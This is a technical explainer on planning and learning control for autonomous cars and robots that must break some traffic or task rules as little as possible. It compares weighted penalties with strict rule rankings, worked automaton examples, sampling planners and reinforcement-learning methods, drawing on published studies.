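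Penalties often use the square of the breach because this suits the solvers, but squaring usually makes the car break any rule that actually restricts it, at least slightly. Suppose the car gains 3 points for each metre it goes over a line. A proportional penalty of 4 points per metre outweighs that gain, so the car stays behind the line. If the penalty is instead 4v² points for a breach of v metres, the car minimises 4v² − 3v by going 3/8 of a metre over. Raising the weight from 4 to 400 shrinks the breach to about 4 millimetres but never to zero, because the squared penalty for a very small breach is less than the gain.

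Engineers usually pick widely separated weights for safety, law and comfort, such as 100 to 10 to 1. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated suitable weights from driving logs and found them nearly equal in 9 of 11 kinds of scenario. The weights only have to be large enough to prevent the trade-offs that are possible in a given situation, including trade-offs against performance. Where the logs restricted the comfort weight, it had to be at least about 89, but the usual scheme set it to 10.

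No single set of weights worked at every sampled moment of an episode, and the median set stayed valid for only one sampling interval. The researchers therefore suggest checking the weights while driving and switching to the level-by-level method when the weights fail, but their check caught only some of the failures.

### Small serious breaches and long minor ones

Even if an exact ranking were easy to compute, a designer might not want it. Suppose the car can pass a long queue of stalled vehicles by spending a minute in the oncoming lane, or cut that to 10 seconds by letting one wheel touch an empty sidewalk for a fifth of a second. A strict ranking that puts the sidewalk rule above the lane rule keeps the car in the oncoming lane for the full minute. With weights of 20 per second for the sidewalk and 1 per second for the lane, the short route has a penalty of 14 and the long one 60, so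 the car touches the sidewalk, as most drivers probably would.

The same weights also favor 2 seconds on a crowded sidewalk over 41 seconds in the oncoming lane. The argument for strict ranks is that no amount of convenience should justify a serious breach. An earlier controller from the TORC group shows that large weights don't remove the problem. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) separate the weights of four priority levels by orders of magnitude, with collision avoidance at the top. They acknowledge that a large enough benefit at a lower level can still outweigh a safety violation, and describe the result as a bias towards the priorities rather than a strict ranking.

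Strict ranks can also produce a worse accident. Censi and colleagues tested their planner with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more room to brake before impact. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked above avoiding other collisions, the planner kept the car in its lane to avoid being at fault, and the car hit the vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher expected speed.

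Much of this dispute depends on how the designer scores violations of the top rule. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. If the sidewalk rule were likewise scored only by time spent near pedestrians, a wheel on an empty sidewalk would score zero and a strict ranking would permit it. Priority classes offer another compromise, since the designer can put rules in the same class only when trading between them is acceptable.

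### Who sets the priorities

At first, engineers ranked the rules. NuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules in 2019, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They thought that only human safety had an undisputed place in the ranking, at the top. In their view, national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, rather than leaving the choice to engineers.

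Existing law settles some conflicts and leaves others open. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) takes its priorities from the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. These rules cover pairs of vessels. If one vessel is overtaking yours while another crosses your path, you may have to hold your course for the first and turn to starboard for the second. Avoiding a collision takes precedence over both duties, but the rules don't set an order between the two.

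Lercher and colleagues leave the two duties incomparable rather than invent a priority. Each vessel's operator may then add private aims, such as saving fuel, and settle what the law leaves open, but may not reverse a legal priority. The researchers look for equilibria, combinations of routes in which no vessel can do better by changing only its own route. A combination counts as legal if each vessel breaks the law as little as possible given what the others do. Lercher and colleagues prove that private additions can remove equilibria but not create them, so no operator's preferences can turn an illegal combination into an equilibrium. Weighted sums lack this guarantee, because changing one weight can change the behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. In seven test encounters with two to four vessels, the researchers traced every violation to a conflicting duty of higher or incomparable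 priority, or to a rule that no available route could satisfy.

Law also contains exceptions, which a ranking of violations represents poorly. If a police officer waves a car through a red light, the light no longer binds the driver, so driving through it isn't a case of breaking a minor rule to obey a major one. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, use defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions in which one rule can override another. It can also express repair duties, which apply after a breach. For example, a robot must not enter the cell, but if it is in the cell, it must leave.

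The planner was tested on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green. One version of the planner ignored this rule, one applied a fixed penalty to each push that broke it, and one discarded every push that it predicted would break it. Each version ran for 400 episodes.

| Treatment of illegal pushes | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell rule |
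|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Priced | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discarded | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The last planner broke the law mostly because it misjudged where the cube would end up. These errors also lowered its success rate, because an illegal entry could turn the sign red, which obliged the robot to stop. Under the full set of laws, it complied in 64.7% of episodes. Adding a 4-centimetre margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7% and also improved the success rate. Perception errors also triggered repair duties by mistake. In 68 of 129 cases, the cube wasn't in the forbidden cell.

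The wording of the law also left the engineers to decide which part of the cube had to stay out of the cell. If only the centre had to, the last planner's compliance over the same episodes would be 94.8% instead of 65.5%. That difference is larger than the gain from the margin.

Human judgements can be used to check a ranking. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and sorted them into seven groups, because the individual rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. They ranked safety-critical rules first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, predictability to others, and precautions. They checked this order against an existing dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. It agreed with the human preference in 80.9% of comparisons, and tuning thresholds such as the required clearance raised agreement to 81.8%.

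Reordering the groups for each scenario, with safety-critical rules fixed at the top, raised agreement with the combined human preference to between 85.1% and 86.0%. The median annotator agreed with that preference about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But the algorithm chose each order to fit the human labels, so the gain doesn't show that anyone could pick the right order for a new scenario in advance.

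In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The default rule order favoured a lane change to give them more room, while most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. The reordered version put predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues suggest that people were judging who had caused the violation. If so, the better remedy may be to score the car's violations separately from those caused by others.

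The comparison left out the rules on progress and passenger comfort because of limits in the dataset, so it gives no evidence on how people would rank reaching the destination against staying in the lane, the choice the car faces on the blocked road.

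## Planning the least-violating route when the robot's motion is known

The planner in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* follows the "task first" aim: the robot must reach its goal, and the rules only help to choose among the routes that get there. Tůmová, who led that work, sets out the full method in her thesis. The planner needs three inputs:

- a map of the robot's possible motions, with a finite number of states, the length of each move between them, and labels such as "sidewalk";
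- a task of the form "go from A to B";
- a set of safety rules, each with a weight and a priority class.

The planner compares routes from A to B class by class, starting with the top class, and returns the one with the lowest level of unsafety. If several routes tie, it returns the shortest. The route must reach B because a robot that stays where it is breaks no rule.

### A map of five cells

Suppose the map of the blocked road has five cells. The car starts in S, and its goal is G. V is at the edge of the car's lane, where the car can see past the stalled vehicle. L is the oncoming lane, and W is the sidewalk. The car can move from S to V, L or W, from V to L, and from L or W to G. Every move has length 1.

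The top priority class contains one rule, "never be on the sidewalk", with weight 1. The lower class contains "stay out of the oncoming lane", with weight 1, and "enter the oncoming lane only after visiting V", with weight 3.

The planner turns each rule into a weighted automaton by adding the loops described earlier, which let the automaton accept a forbidden moment for a penalty. The sidewalk and lane rules need one state each. The rule about V needs two, "not looked" and "looked", because the penalty for entering L depends on whether the car has been to V.

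Next, the planner combines the three automata into one, which has 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 states. Each transition has a list of penalties, one for each priority class. Entering L without looking adds 1 + 3 = 4 to the lower class's penalty, and entering it after looking adds 1.

The planner then pairs every cell with every state of the combined automaton to form the product automaton. Cell L appears in it twice, once for a car that has looked and once for a car that hasn't, so every move now has three fixed numbers: the sidewalk penalty, the lower-class penalty and the distance.

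Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, can now search the product. It repeatedly takes the unprocessed state with the lowest cost so far and computes the cost of reaching each state one move away. The only change is that it compares costs in lexicographic order.

| Step | State processed | Cost so far | States one move further on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, not looked | (0, 0, 0) | V, looked: (0, 0, 1); L, not looked: (0, 4, 1); W, not looked: (1, 0, 1) |
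| 2 | V, looked | (0, 0, 1) | L, looked: (0, 1, 2) |
| 3 | L, looked | (0, 1, 2) | G, looked: (0, 1, 3) |
| 4 | G, looked | (0, 1, 3) | none, the car has arrived |

The car looks first and then passes through the oncoming lane. Driving straight into L would have given a total of (0, 4, 2), and taking the sidewalk (1, 0, 2). Both routes are shorter, but the algorithm never follows them to the end because, after one move, each already has a higher total than the complete route through V, and no later move can lower it.

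Tůmová proves that the lowest-weight path through the product always gives a least-violating route, but the product can be large. Her test map had 240 cells and four possible headings, giving 960 states. Her four rules had automata with 1, 5, 1 and 5 states, so the product had 960 × 25 = 24,000 states. Another rule with a five-state automaton would have multiplied that by five. On a laptop, her program took about 8 minutes to build the product and between 1 and 20 minutes to search it.

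The test map had three parallel roads leading north. With no obstacles, the car travelled 20 units. When obstacles stood in its lane on two of the roads, it took the third, travelling 30 units without breaking any rules. When all three roads had an obstacle, it passed one of them on the wrong side, on a route scored (0, 4, 22). It drove on the sidewalk only when every route required it. In one such case, two routes had the same violations, (3, 1), and the planner chose the one that was 20 units long over the one that was 22.

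A planner can create the product's states only as the search reaches them, as Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025) do in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*. They guide the search with an estimate of the remaining cost, based on how far the automaton is from completing the task. This makes the search faster, but because the estimate can be too high, the search isn't guaranteed to find the best route.

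They also let users set penalties for substitutes for parts of a task. In their example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, it may get the bread from a bakery for a penalty of 5, get the ice cream from a nearby shop for 7, or leave out the ice cream for 12. The planner combines these penalties with the distance in a weighted sum, so leaving out the ice cream could be the better choice if the trip to get it is long enough.

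### From cells to drivable curves

A real car can't turn on the spot and roll into the next square. MVRRT*, the algorithm that Reyes Castro and colleagues developed for the golf cart, builds its map from the car's equations of motion. With position (x, y), heading θ and constant speed v, these are

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u, with |u| ≤ 1

where the prime means rate of change and u is the steering command. The limit on u prevents the car from turning too sharply. The algorithm repeats four steps:

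1. Sample: pick a random position and heading.
2. Connect: compute the quickest drivable curve to the new state from each existing state nearby. Discard any curve that passes through an obstacle, and add the rest to the product automaton with their penalties.
3. Update: choose the predecessor that gives the new state the lowest level of unsafety, and use travel time to break ties.
4. Rewire: check whether any neighbouring state now has a better route through the new one, and if so, switch it to that route.

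"Nearby" means within a radius of γ(log n / n)^(1/d), where n is the number of states in the map so far, d is the number of dimensions (three for this car) and γ is a constant. The radius shrinks as the map fills up, so the number of neighbours to check grows only in proportion to log n. The algorithm can return a route as soon as it finds one and keep improving it while time remains.

The main theorem says that the route xₙ found with n states converges to the best route x*:

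P( lim ‖xₙ − x*‖ = 0 as n → ∞ ) = 1

Here x* is the quickest route among those that reach the goal with the lowest possible level of unsafety. The theorem assumes that some route to the goal exists, the region is bounded, the equations of motion are correct and reasonably smooth, and γ is large enough. The algorithm also needs a way to compute the quickest curve between two states, which is easy for this simple car model. The theorem doesn't guarantee how good the route is after any particular number of samples.

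Reyes Castro and colleagues only sketch the proof. They place a chain of small overlapping balls along the best route and argue that each ball will eventually contain a sample, so the map will contain a route close to the best one. The argument relies on an earlier optimality proof for RRT*, the algorithm that MVRRT* extends. *Revisiting the Asymptotic Optimality of RRT* (2019) found a logical gap in that earlier proof. Samples have to land in successive balls in the right order. The earlier proof showed this only for each neighbouring pair of balls, which doesn't guarantee a correctly ordered chain from start to goal. The 2019 paper gives a corrected proof for RRT*.

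The sketch also assumes that any route close enough to the best one is equally safe. This assumption fails if the best route runs exactly along the kerb, where even the smallest deviation can put the car on the sidewalk.

The MVRRT* definition also has a problem with rules that depend on the past. Tůmová's penalized loops leave the automaton in the same state, but MVRRT* adds penalized transitions between any two states. Suppose a car enters the oncoming lane without looking and makes five moves there. Tůmová's loops penalize all five moves under the rule about V. Under the MVRRT* definition, the automaton can jump to "looked" on the first move, so only that move is penalized. The total is then lower than the level of unsafety it is supposed to equal. The two constructions agree for the road rules in the experiments, which need only one state each.

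### More computing time, fewer violations

The simulations used three priority classes, with the sidewalk rule first, the rule against crossing solid lines second, and the rules against wrong-way driving and crossing dotted lines together in third. In a test without the solid-line rule, the level of unsafety was (0, 0, 28.3) after 60 seconds of computing and (0, 0, 1.6) after 120 seconds. The later route was much longer, with a travel time of 215.8, and broke the direction rule only briefly as the car turned into its lane. It ranks higher because travel time only breaks ties, though a passenger might prefer the earlier route.

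In a test with all the rules, the algorithm first found a route that crossed a solid line twice, with a level of unsafety of (0, 2, 48.1). With more computation, it found a route that crossed only once, with a level of (0, 1, 25.17).

The paper is inconsistent about how long that improvement took. Its text gives 15 seconds for the early route and about 300 for the later one, while the figure caption gives 20 and 120. The caption also mentions three dotted-line crossings on the later route, which at 10 points each would alone total 30, more than the reported 25.17.

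Even the shortest of these times, 15 seconds, is too long for a moving vehicle. At about 10 km/h, the golf cart in Singapore would have travelled more than 40 metres in that time. The researchers sped up the search by deleting parts of the map that the cart could no longer reach and by concentrating the random samples where they were most useful. The software stopped adding samples once the level of unsafety had nearly stopped changing. The cart therefore followed a good route that was found quickly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this route was the best.

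In the trial the paper illustrates, the cart returned to its own lane on a bend, even though the quickest route cut through the oncoming lane. The paper gives no success rate over repeated trials.

For longer trips, *Minimum violation scLTL motion planning for mobility on demand* (Vasile, Tůmová and colleagues, 2017) uses one planner to choose roads across the whole network and another to plan the next stretch of driving. The two planners regularly update each other. The method handles passengers' requests that conflict with the road rules, and the researchers prove that its trajectory minimises the level of violation. They tested the method in simulation.

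### Packing twelve ranked rules into one number

Dijkstra's algorithm works because a route's weight is the sum of the weights of its moves. Robustness values in signal temporal logic don't add up this way, because the robustness of an "always" rule is its value at the worst moment. Halder and colleagues therefore generate whole trajectories and score each one.

Their measure takes account of both the size and the duration of a breach. For each moment at which the car is breaking a rule, the software looks ahead to the end of that breach and finds the largest value of

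w · τ/K + (size of the breach τ steps later)

where K is the number of steps in the planning horizon and w sets the importance of time. For an "always" rule with one condition, the score is the largest of these values over the whole trajectory.

In the driving tests, K and w were both 15, so each extra 0.2-second step over the line adds 1 to the score, as much as going another metre over it. A car that is 0.8 metres over the line for five steps in a row scores 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, and for ten steps it scores 9.8. Standard robustness is −0.8 in both cases. Separate breaches are not added together, so a car that goes 0.8 metres over the line for five steps, returns, and does it again still scores 4.8.

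The software then rounds each score to one of a limited number of levels, with level 0 reserved for full compliance. Without rounding, a strict ranking would place a route with violation scores of (3.005, 100) ahead of one with (3.006, 2), although the difference on the more important rule, listed first, is negligible.

Finally, it packs the levels into a single number by giving each rule its own group of binary digits, with the most important rule on the left. In the paper's example, avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, and progress ranks above staying in the lane. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane keeping 0 to 3. These need one, three and two digits, so the packed number is

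32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

| Trajectory past a broken-down vehicle | Collision | Progress | Lane | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The worst lane score adds 3, which is less than one level of progress adds. The worst progress and lane scores together add 27, which is less than a collision adds. Comparing packed numbers therefore gives the same order as comparing the rounded scores rule by rule.

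Rounding can introduce errors. The car that gets furthest makes more progress than the one in the row above it, but both fall into progress level 1, so the lane rule decides between them and reverses their order. On 10,000 small artificial problems with known exact answers, the error shrank as the researchers added levels.

Using only two levels for collisions, as Halder and colleagues also did in their driving tests, has a more worrying effect. If every trajectory leads to a collision, the planner has no reason under that rule to prefer a gentle impact to a violent one. The researchers note that other choices of levels are possible.

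### Speed and approval

To find a trajectory with a low packed number, the solver starts with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, creates up to 1,000 random variations of it and simulates each one. It then averages the variations, giving far more weight to those with low packed numbers. It does this 20 times, varying the commands less each time, and returns the best trajectory it has tried. Because it tries a limited number of variations, it may miss the best possible trajectory.

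Halder and colleagues tested the planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad benchmark. The planner took 0.38 seconds on average, while solving one priority level at a time took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenarios. In the other scenarios, the two methods found solutions of nearly equal quality.

The failure rate is weaker evidence about level-by-level planning in general, because the researchers ran it with their own sampling solver, which discarded every random trajectory that didn't match the best scores already found for higher rules. Few random trajectories are likely to pass this test. The comparison with five other solvers is fairer, because they all minimised the same packed number with about the same number of samples. The new solver did at least as well in 74% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the competitor.

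The planner isn't yet fast enough to control a car at the rate used in the simulation. The simulated car follows each plan for 0.2 seconds before planning again, but computing a plan takes almost twice that long on a workstation processor. Real-world tests are still to come.

The ranking for the driving tests also differs from the one in the small example. Staying in the lane is sixth of the 12 rules, and keeping to the schedule is last. The tenth rule, keeping up with traffic, doesn't apply behind a slow vehicle in the same lane. With this ranking, the car would wait behind the broken-down vehicle on the blocked road. The same software passes that vehicle when progress ranks above lane keeping.

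Halder and colleagues intend the minimum-violation planner as a fallback. An ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that satisfies every rule, and a second program may try to repair one that doesn't. The minimum-violation planner runs only if neither produces a compliant trajectory. Because it breaks rules on purpose, they write that its manoeuvres "should be approved by a control instance", such as a remote safety operator or an automated checker. If approval is refused, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The experiments test only the planner, so they don't show how quickly a person could judge a request for approval or how often it would be refused.

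### When the model or the map is wrong

The proofs for these planners apply only to the model, so an error in the map can make a route that breaks rules appear to break none. Suppose the map of five cells lacks the label "sidewalk" on W. The route through W then scores (0, 0, 2), better than any other route, so the car drives over the sidewalk while its software reports no violations. The golf cart ran a similar risk because it detected obstacles with lasers but took the positions of lanes and sidewalks from maps made in advance.

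Motion errors can also change which route is best. Tůmová's planner, like that of Kamale and colleagues, assumes every move ends at the location the map gives. Suppose one in ten attempts to move from V to L puts the car on the sidewalk. The route through V then has an expected sidewalk penalty of 0.1, while driving straight into L still has none. If the designer ranks routes by expected penalties, the car should skip V, but a planner that ignores the chance of a slip would still send it through V.

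Other people are harder to model than the car. Tůmová treats obstacles as stationary, and Halder and colleagues predict that every other road user will keep its present velocity. In one of their simulations, the car planned to cross an intersection because an impatient driver showed no sign of moving. The driver then cut in front, and the car had to brake hard. Because it replanned frequently, it could respond, but only after the prediction had failed.

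A designer who knows the probability that the robot will slip can include it in an MDP and plan with it. If nobody knows that probability, the robot has to learn from its own attempts.

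## Learning least-violating control when the robot's motion is unknown

The golf cart's planner could join two positions with a drivable curve because it had equations for how the cart turns. Without those equations, it couldn't compute the curve or check whether a route that looks legal on the map would put a wheel on the sidewalk. Controllers that follow a finished route usually need the equations too.

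Reinforcement learning can work without the equations of motion if the robot earns rewards often enough. One obvious scheme rewards the robot whenever the automaton changes state, for instance when the robot reaches a region it has to visit. Random movements will sometimes earn that reward in an open room, but hardly ever among obstacles. If reaching the first region takes 20 correct moves in a row, each chosen from four directions, random choices succeed about once in 10¹² attempts. Every failed attempt scores zero, so the robot can't tell which attempts came close.

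The robot may then learn to pursue a second source of reward instead of following the rule. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. It also earns a point whenever it enters one of several small purple regions. The robot gets no reward for following the rule until it has visited all three colours, but it can earn purple points sooner. After training, it collected the purple points and ignored the rule.

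If obstacles enclose one of the regions, the robot never receives the reward for visiting it or for any of the steps that should follow. In *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022) address both problems by separating planning from control. The robot must have a map of obstacles and labelled regions in advance, which a planner uses to find the least-violating route. A deep-learning algorithm then learns to drive the route without any equations of motion.

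### Changing labels instead of deleting moments

In an ordinary automaton, each arrow from one state to another requires certain labels. The arrow from "waiting for region 2" to "waiting for region 3" is open only while the robot is in region 2. Cai and colleagues relax the automaton so that it can follow any of its arrows wherever the robot is, and they charge for the mismatch. The violation cost of a move is the smallest number of labels that would have to switch between true and false to open the arrow:

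cost = min Σ |vᵢ − v′ᵢ|

Here vᵢ is 1 if label i is true at the robot's location and 0 otherwise. For a set of labels that opens the arrow, v′ᵢ is 1 if label i is in the set and 0 otherwise. The minimum is taken over all such sets.

Suppose a robot has to visit regions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, but obstacles enclose region 2. The route is 8 metres from the start to region 1, 12 metres from region 1 to region 3, and 10 metres from the start directly to region 3. On empty floor, the labels for all three regions are false. The automaton can move past "waiting for region 2" there only if one label changes from false to true, so skipping region 2 carries a penalty of 1. The penalty for skipping either of the other regions is also 1.

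The planner minimises path length plus β times violation cost, where β is a large weight.

| Plan | Path length | Violation cost | Total, β = 5 | Total, β = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 m | 3 | 15 | 3,000 |
| Visit region 1 only | 8 m | 2 | 18 | 2,008 |
| Visit region 3 only | 10 m | 2 | 20 | 2,010 |
| Visit region 1, then region 3 | 20 m | 1 | 25 | 1,020 |

With β = 1,000 the robot visits both of the regions it can reach. With β = 5 it never leaves the start, because the penalty for skipping a region is smaller than the penalty for driving to it. In this example β has to exceed 12 metres. Cai and colleagues say only that β should be much greater than 1, but because violation costs are whole numbers, any β greater than the length of the shortest least-violating route is enough.

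The level of unsafety could not have scored this task, because deleting moments from a drive cannot add a missing visit. Changing labels can repair both a forbidden visit and a missing one.

The cost also doesn't reward getting close, so the planner doesn't send the robot anywhere near region 2, although leaving a parcel outside the door might be better than not delivering it. And it treats all labels alike, unless the designer adds weights like those Kamale and colleagues give to substitutes. Without weights, missing the pharmacy adds as much to the cost as missing the coffee machine, and a step on the sidewalk adds as much as a step in the oncoming lane.

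Tasks that never end need an extra step. If the robot has to patrol the three regions forever, it misses region 2 on every lap. The paper's definition adds up violations over the whole infinite run, so every policy would have an infinite total and we could not tell which is best. In practice, the planner splits the route into a lead-in, which the robot drives once, and a loop, which it repeats. It then counts the violations in a single lap.

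### Training one controller for each piece

Cai and colleagues find the route with a method related to the golf cart's random tree search, but theirs joins nearby positions with straight lines instead of drivable curves.

They then cut the route wherever the automaton changes state. Each piece is a small task in which the robot must reach one destination while avoiding all obstacles. In the example, skipping region 2 takes no driving, so the robot only has to learn to drive from the start to region 1 and from there to region 3.

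For each piece, the software draws a small circle around every waypoint on the route (a sphere, if the robot flies) and computes the remaining distance from each waypoint to the destination. The reward at each step depends on the first of these conditions that applies:

1. The robot is touching an obstacle: a negative reward.
2. It has reached the destination: a large positive reward.
3. It is in a circle closer to the destination than any it has entered before in this episode: a small positive reward.
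4. Otherwise: zero.

If the remaining distances along a drive are 10, 8, 9, 8 and 6 metres, the robot earns the small reward for the first 8 and for the 6. It gets nothing for returning to 8, so it can't collect reward by going back and forth. Because the reward depends on the shortest distance so far, the state has to include that distance for the problem to remain an MDP.

The distance is measured along the planned route, which matters in clutter. If a wall stands between the robot and its goal, a reward based on straight-line distance drops as soon as the robot sets off around the wall, whereas the distance along the route shrinks only if the robot makes real progress. The robot doesn't have to pass through every circle, so it can cut a corner or swing wide where its turning radius requires it.

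Soft actor-critic, a standard deep-learning algorithm, then trains a separate controller for each piece. The controllers can train in parallel. Training starts from random velocities and accelerations because the robot must begin each new piece at the speed it had at the end of the previous one.

### Simulated tests with a car and a quadrotor

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor, both among dense, randomly placed obstacles. The car had to visit three regions in order and return to its starting point. The quadrotor had to visit three regions in any order. In both cases obstacles enclosed the second region. They tested each task both as a one-off and as a task the robot had to repeat forever.

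The new method learned better than three alternatives on both robots. The first alternative used a single reward that combined progress through the automaton with violation cost. The second rewarded the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the destination, and the third used the new reward but trained one controller on the entire route. When the researchers removed the obstacles around the second region, the new method completed the full task without any violation. Each piece of the route also took less time to train with the new method than with a straight-line reward.

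Another test placed 12 goal regions at random, 50 times in each environment, and compared the new method with the group's earlier planner-guided method (Cai, Aasi and colleagues, 2022, *Overcoming Exploration*), which assumes that the robot can complete the task. The new method found a plan in every trial, while the earlier method returned no plan whenever obstacles enclosed a region.

That 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds. The relaxed automaton allows any transition at a penalty, so a plan always exists, even if it skips all 12 regions, and the search was bound to find one given enough time. The rate also covers only planning on a map, and doesn't show how often a trained car or quadrotor completed a plan. The main results on trained controllers are learning curves, all from simulation.

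An older learning method by Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) handles impossible tasks by completing as many of the automaton's goals as it can. Cai and colleagues point out that this works only if the automaton lists the goals separately. The automaton for "visit 1, then 2, then 3" has a single accepting state at the end, so if the robot can't reach region 2, the older method has no goal it can complete.

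### Limits of the guarantee

The main theorem is that if every controller completes its piece from any starting speed and acceleration, together they carry out the task with the least possible violation. Training with random starting speeds makes this condition more plausible but can't prove it. Small failure rates also compound. If each piece of a 12-region patrol succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the robot has an 89% chance of completing one lap and a 30% chance of completing ten. Cai and colleagues suggest checking the trained networks with verification software, but don't report doing so.

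A second theorem is meant to show that the best policy for each piece does complete it, provided that the reward for arriving is large enough. With a small reward of 1 for progress, N waypoints, and at most n steps to the goal, the reward for arriving must be at least

(1 − γᴺ) / γⁿ

That is about 60 for γ = 0.99, 50 waypoints and 500 steps. With this reward, a policy that reaches the goal and stays there always earns more than one that collects every progress reward but never reaches the goal.

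The proof has a gap because it equates failing the piece with never arriving. A robot also fails if it hits an obstacle on its way to the goal. Unless a collision ends the episode or stops the robot, a larger reward for arriving gives the robot more to gain from hitting an obstacle to get there sooner.

"Least possible violation" also refers only to routes on the map. The tree search approaches the best route as the number of samples grows, but its straight lines ignore how the robot moves. If the shortest route goes through a gap that the car can't turn into, training on that piece will fail and the theorem will no longer apply, even if a slightly longer route with the same violation cost would have been easy to drive. The method plans a route, cuts it into pieces, and then trains on them, and it doesn't go back to look for another route if training fails.

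Obstacles are more restrictive here than on the blocked road, because the tree never enters them. If the designer marks the sidewalk as an obstacle, the car will never use it, even to get out of the way of an ambulance.

If the sidewalk is only a label, the planner penalizes each step on it and keeps the route off it where possible. But the learner's reward includes only the destination, the waypoints and the obstacles, so a car can cut across the sidewalk between two waypoints without penalty, and might gain reward by arriving sooner. The theorem therefore doesn't cover soft "stay out" rules. This made no difference in the published tests, because every unavoidable violation was a missed visit. It would matter a great deal for a car in traffic, since nearly all the rules in the earlier sections are "stay out" rules.

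### One reward for visits and violations

The combined reward that did worse in these tests comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021). That paper uses the same label-change cost but no route planner. At each step the robot chooses a movement and a set of labels, possibly different from the true ones, to feed to the automaton. The robot earns a fixed reward whenever the automaton records a required visit, minus β times the number of labels it changed.

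Unlike the 2022 method, this one handles uncertainty about the world. In the tests, a robot moved around a grid of 25 cells, and its forward and backward moves failed 10% of the time. Cells that might contain obstacles surrounded one of the three bases it had to visit. The trained robot went to that base when obstacles were unlikely and skipped it when they were likely. The 2022 planner treats every obstacle on its map as certain, so it could not make this choice.

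The drawback is that the robot may earn more by recording false visits than by making real ones. Suppose the labels are certain, each recorded visit earns 10, and each changed label subtracts β. A robot that stands still and records a false visit at every step earns 10 − β per step. A robot that drives between bases d steps apart earns an average of 10/d per step. If β is 8, standing still earns 2 per step, which is more than driving earns when the bases are over 5 steps apart. Cai, Xiao and colleagues used a reward of 10 and a β of 8 in their first test. Their robot did visit all the bases, but its grid was only five cells wide.

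When β is above 10, the penalty for a false visit exceeds its reward, but setting β too high makes the robot abandon the task. If two of three bases are out of reach, a full round earns 30 − 2β, which is negative when β is above 15, so the robot does better by giving up. The theorem in the 2021 paper shows that, with suitable settings, the best policy keeps completing rounds. It doesn't show that the policy does so with the fewest violations, although the paper presents this as the second aim. The researchers acknowledge that the trade-off could make the robot unsafe, and suggest a separate automaton for hard rules, which the robot must not relax.

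Choosing labels as well as movements also makes learning slower. Five labels give 32 possible label sets, plus an option to move the automaton without reading any label, so five movements become up to 165 actions. Twelve regions and an obstacle label, as in the 50 random trials, would give 8,192 label sets. The 2022 method leaves the choice of labels to the planner, so the learner chooses only how to move.

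### Later learners that keep the rules or report failure

Most recent work on learning from temporal logic focuses on tasks the robot can complete. Shah and colleagues look for the policy with the highest ordinary reward among those most likely to satisfy the rule. Their method, CyclER, makes the rule's reward less rare by listing the paths through the automaton that lead to success and rewarding the robot for progress along whichever path it has followed furthest. In three simulated settings, CyclER found better rule-following policies than earlier reward-shaping methods did.

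Their objective fails when no policy can satisfy the rule. Every policy then has zero probability of satisfying it, so all of them count as "most likely to satisfy the rule" and the robot may pursue only reward. Rewarding progress reduces this problem in practice, but the formal objective doesn't distinguish a small violation from a large one.

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, split the automaton into pieces much as the 2022 method does, each with a destination and a set of things to avoid. Unlike in that method, the things to avoid come from the automaton and change from piece to piece. For example, a green region might be forbidden until the robot has reached a blue one, and allowed afterwards. Training treats avoiding these things as a hard rule. This would close the gap in the 2022 reward, because the learner gets a signal when it enters a forbidden region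 even if there is no obstacle there. A single controller learns to handle any such piece, so the robot can follow instructions it has never seen.

On four complicated navigation tasks with a simulated point robot, the method completed 98% of runs and broke a rule in 1%. The best of the four alternatives completed 87% and broke a rule in 3%. On patrol tasks that ran ten times as long as the training episodes, the method broke a rule in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for the same alternative.

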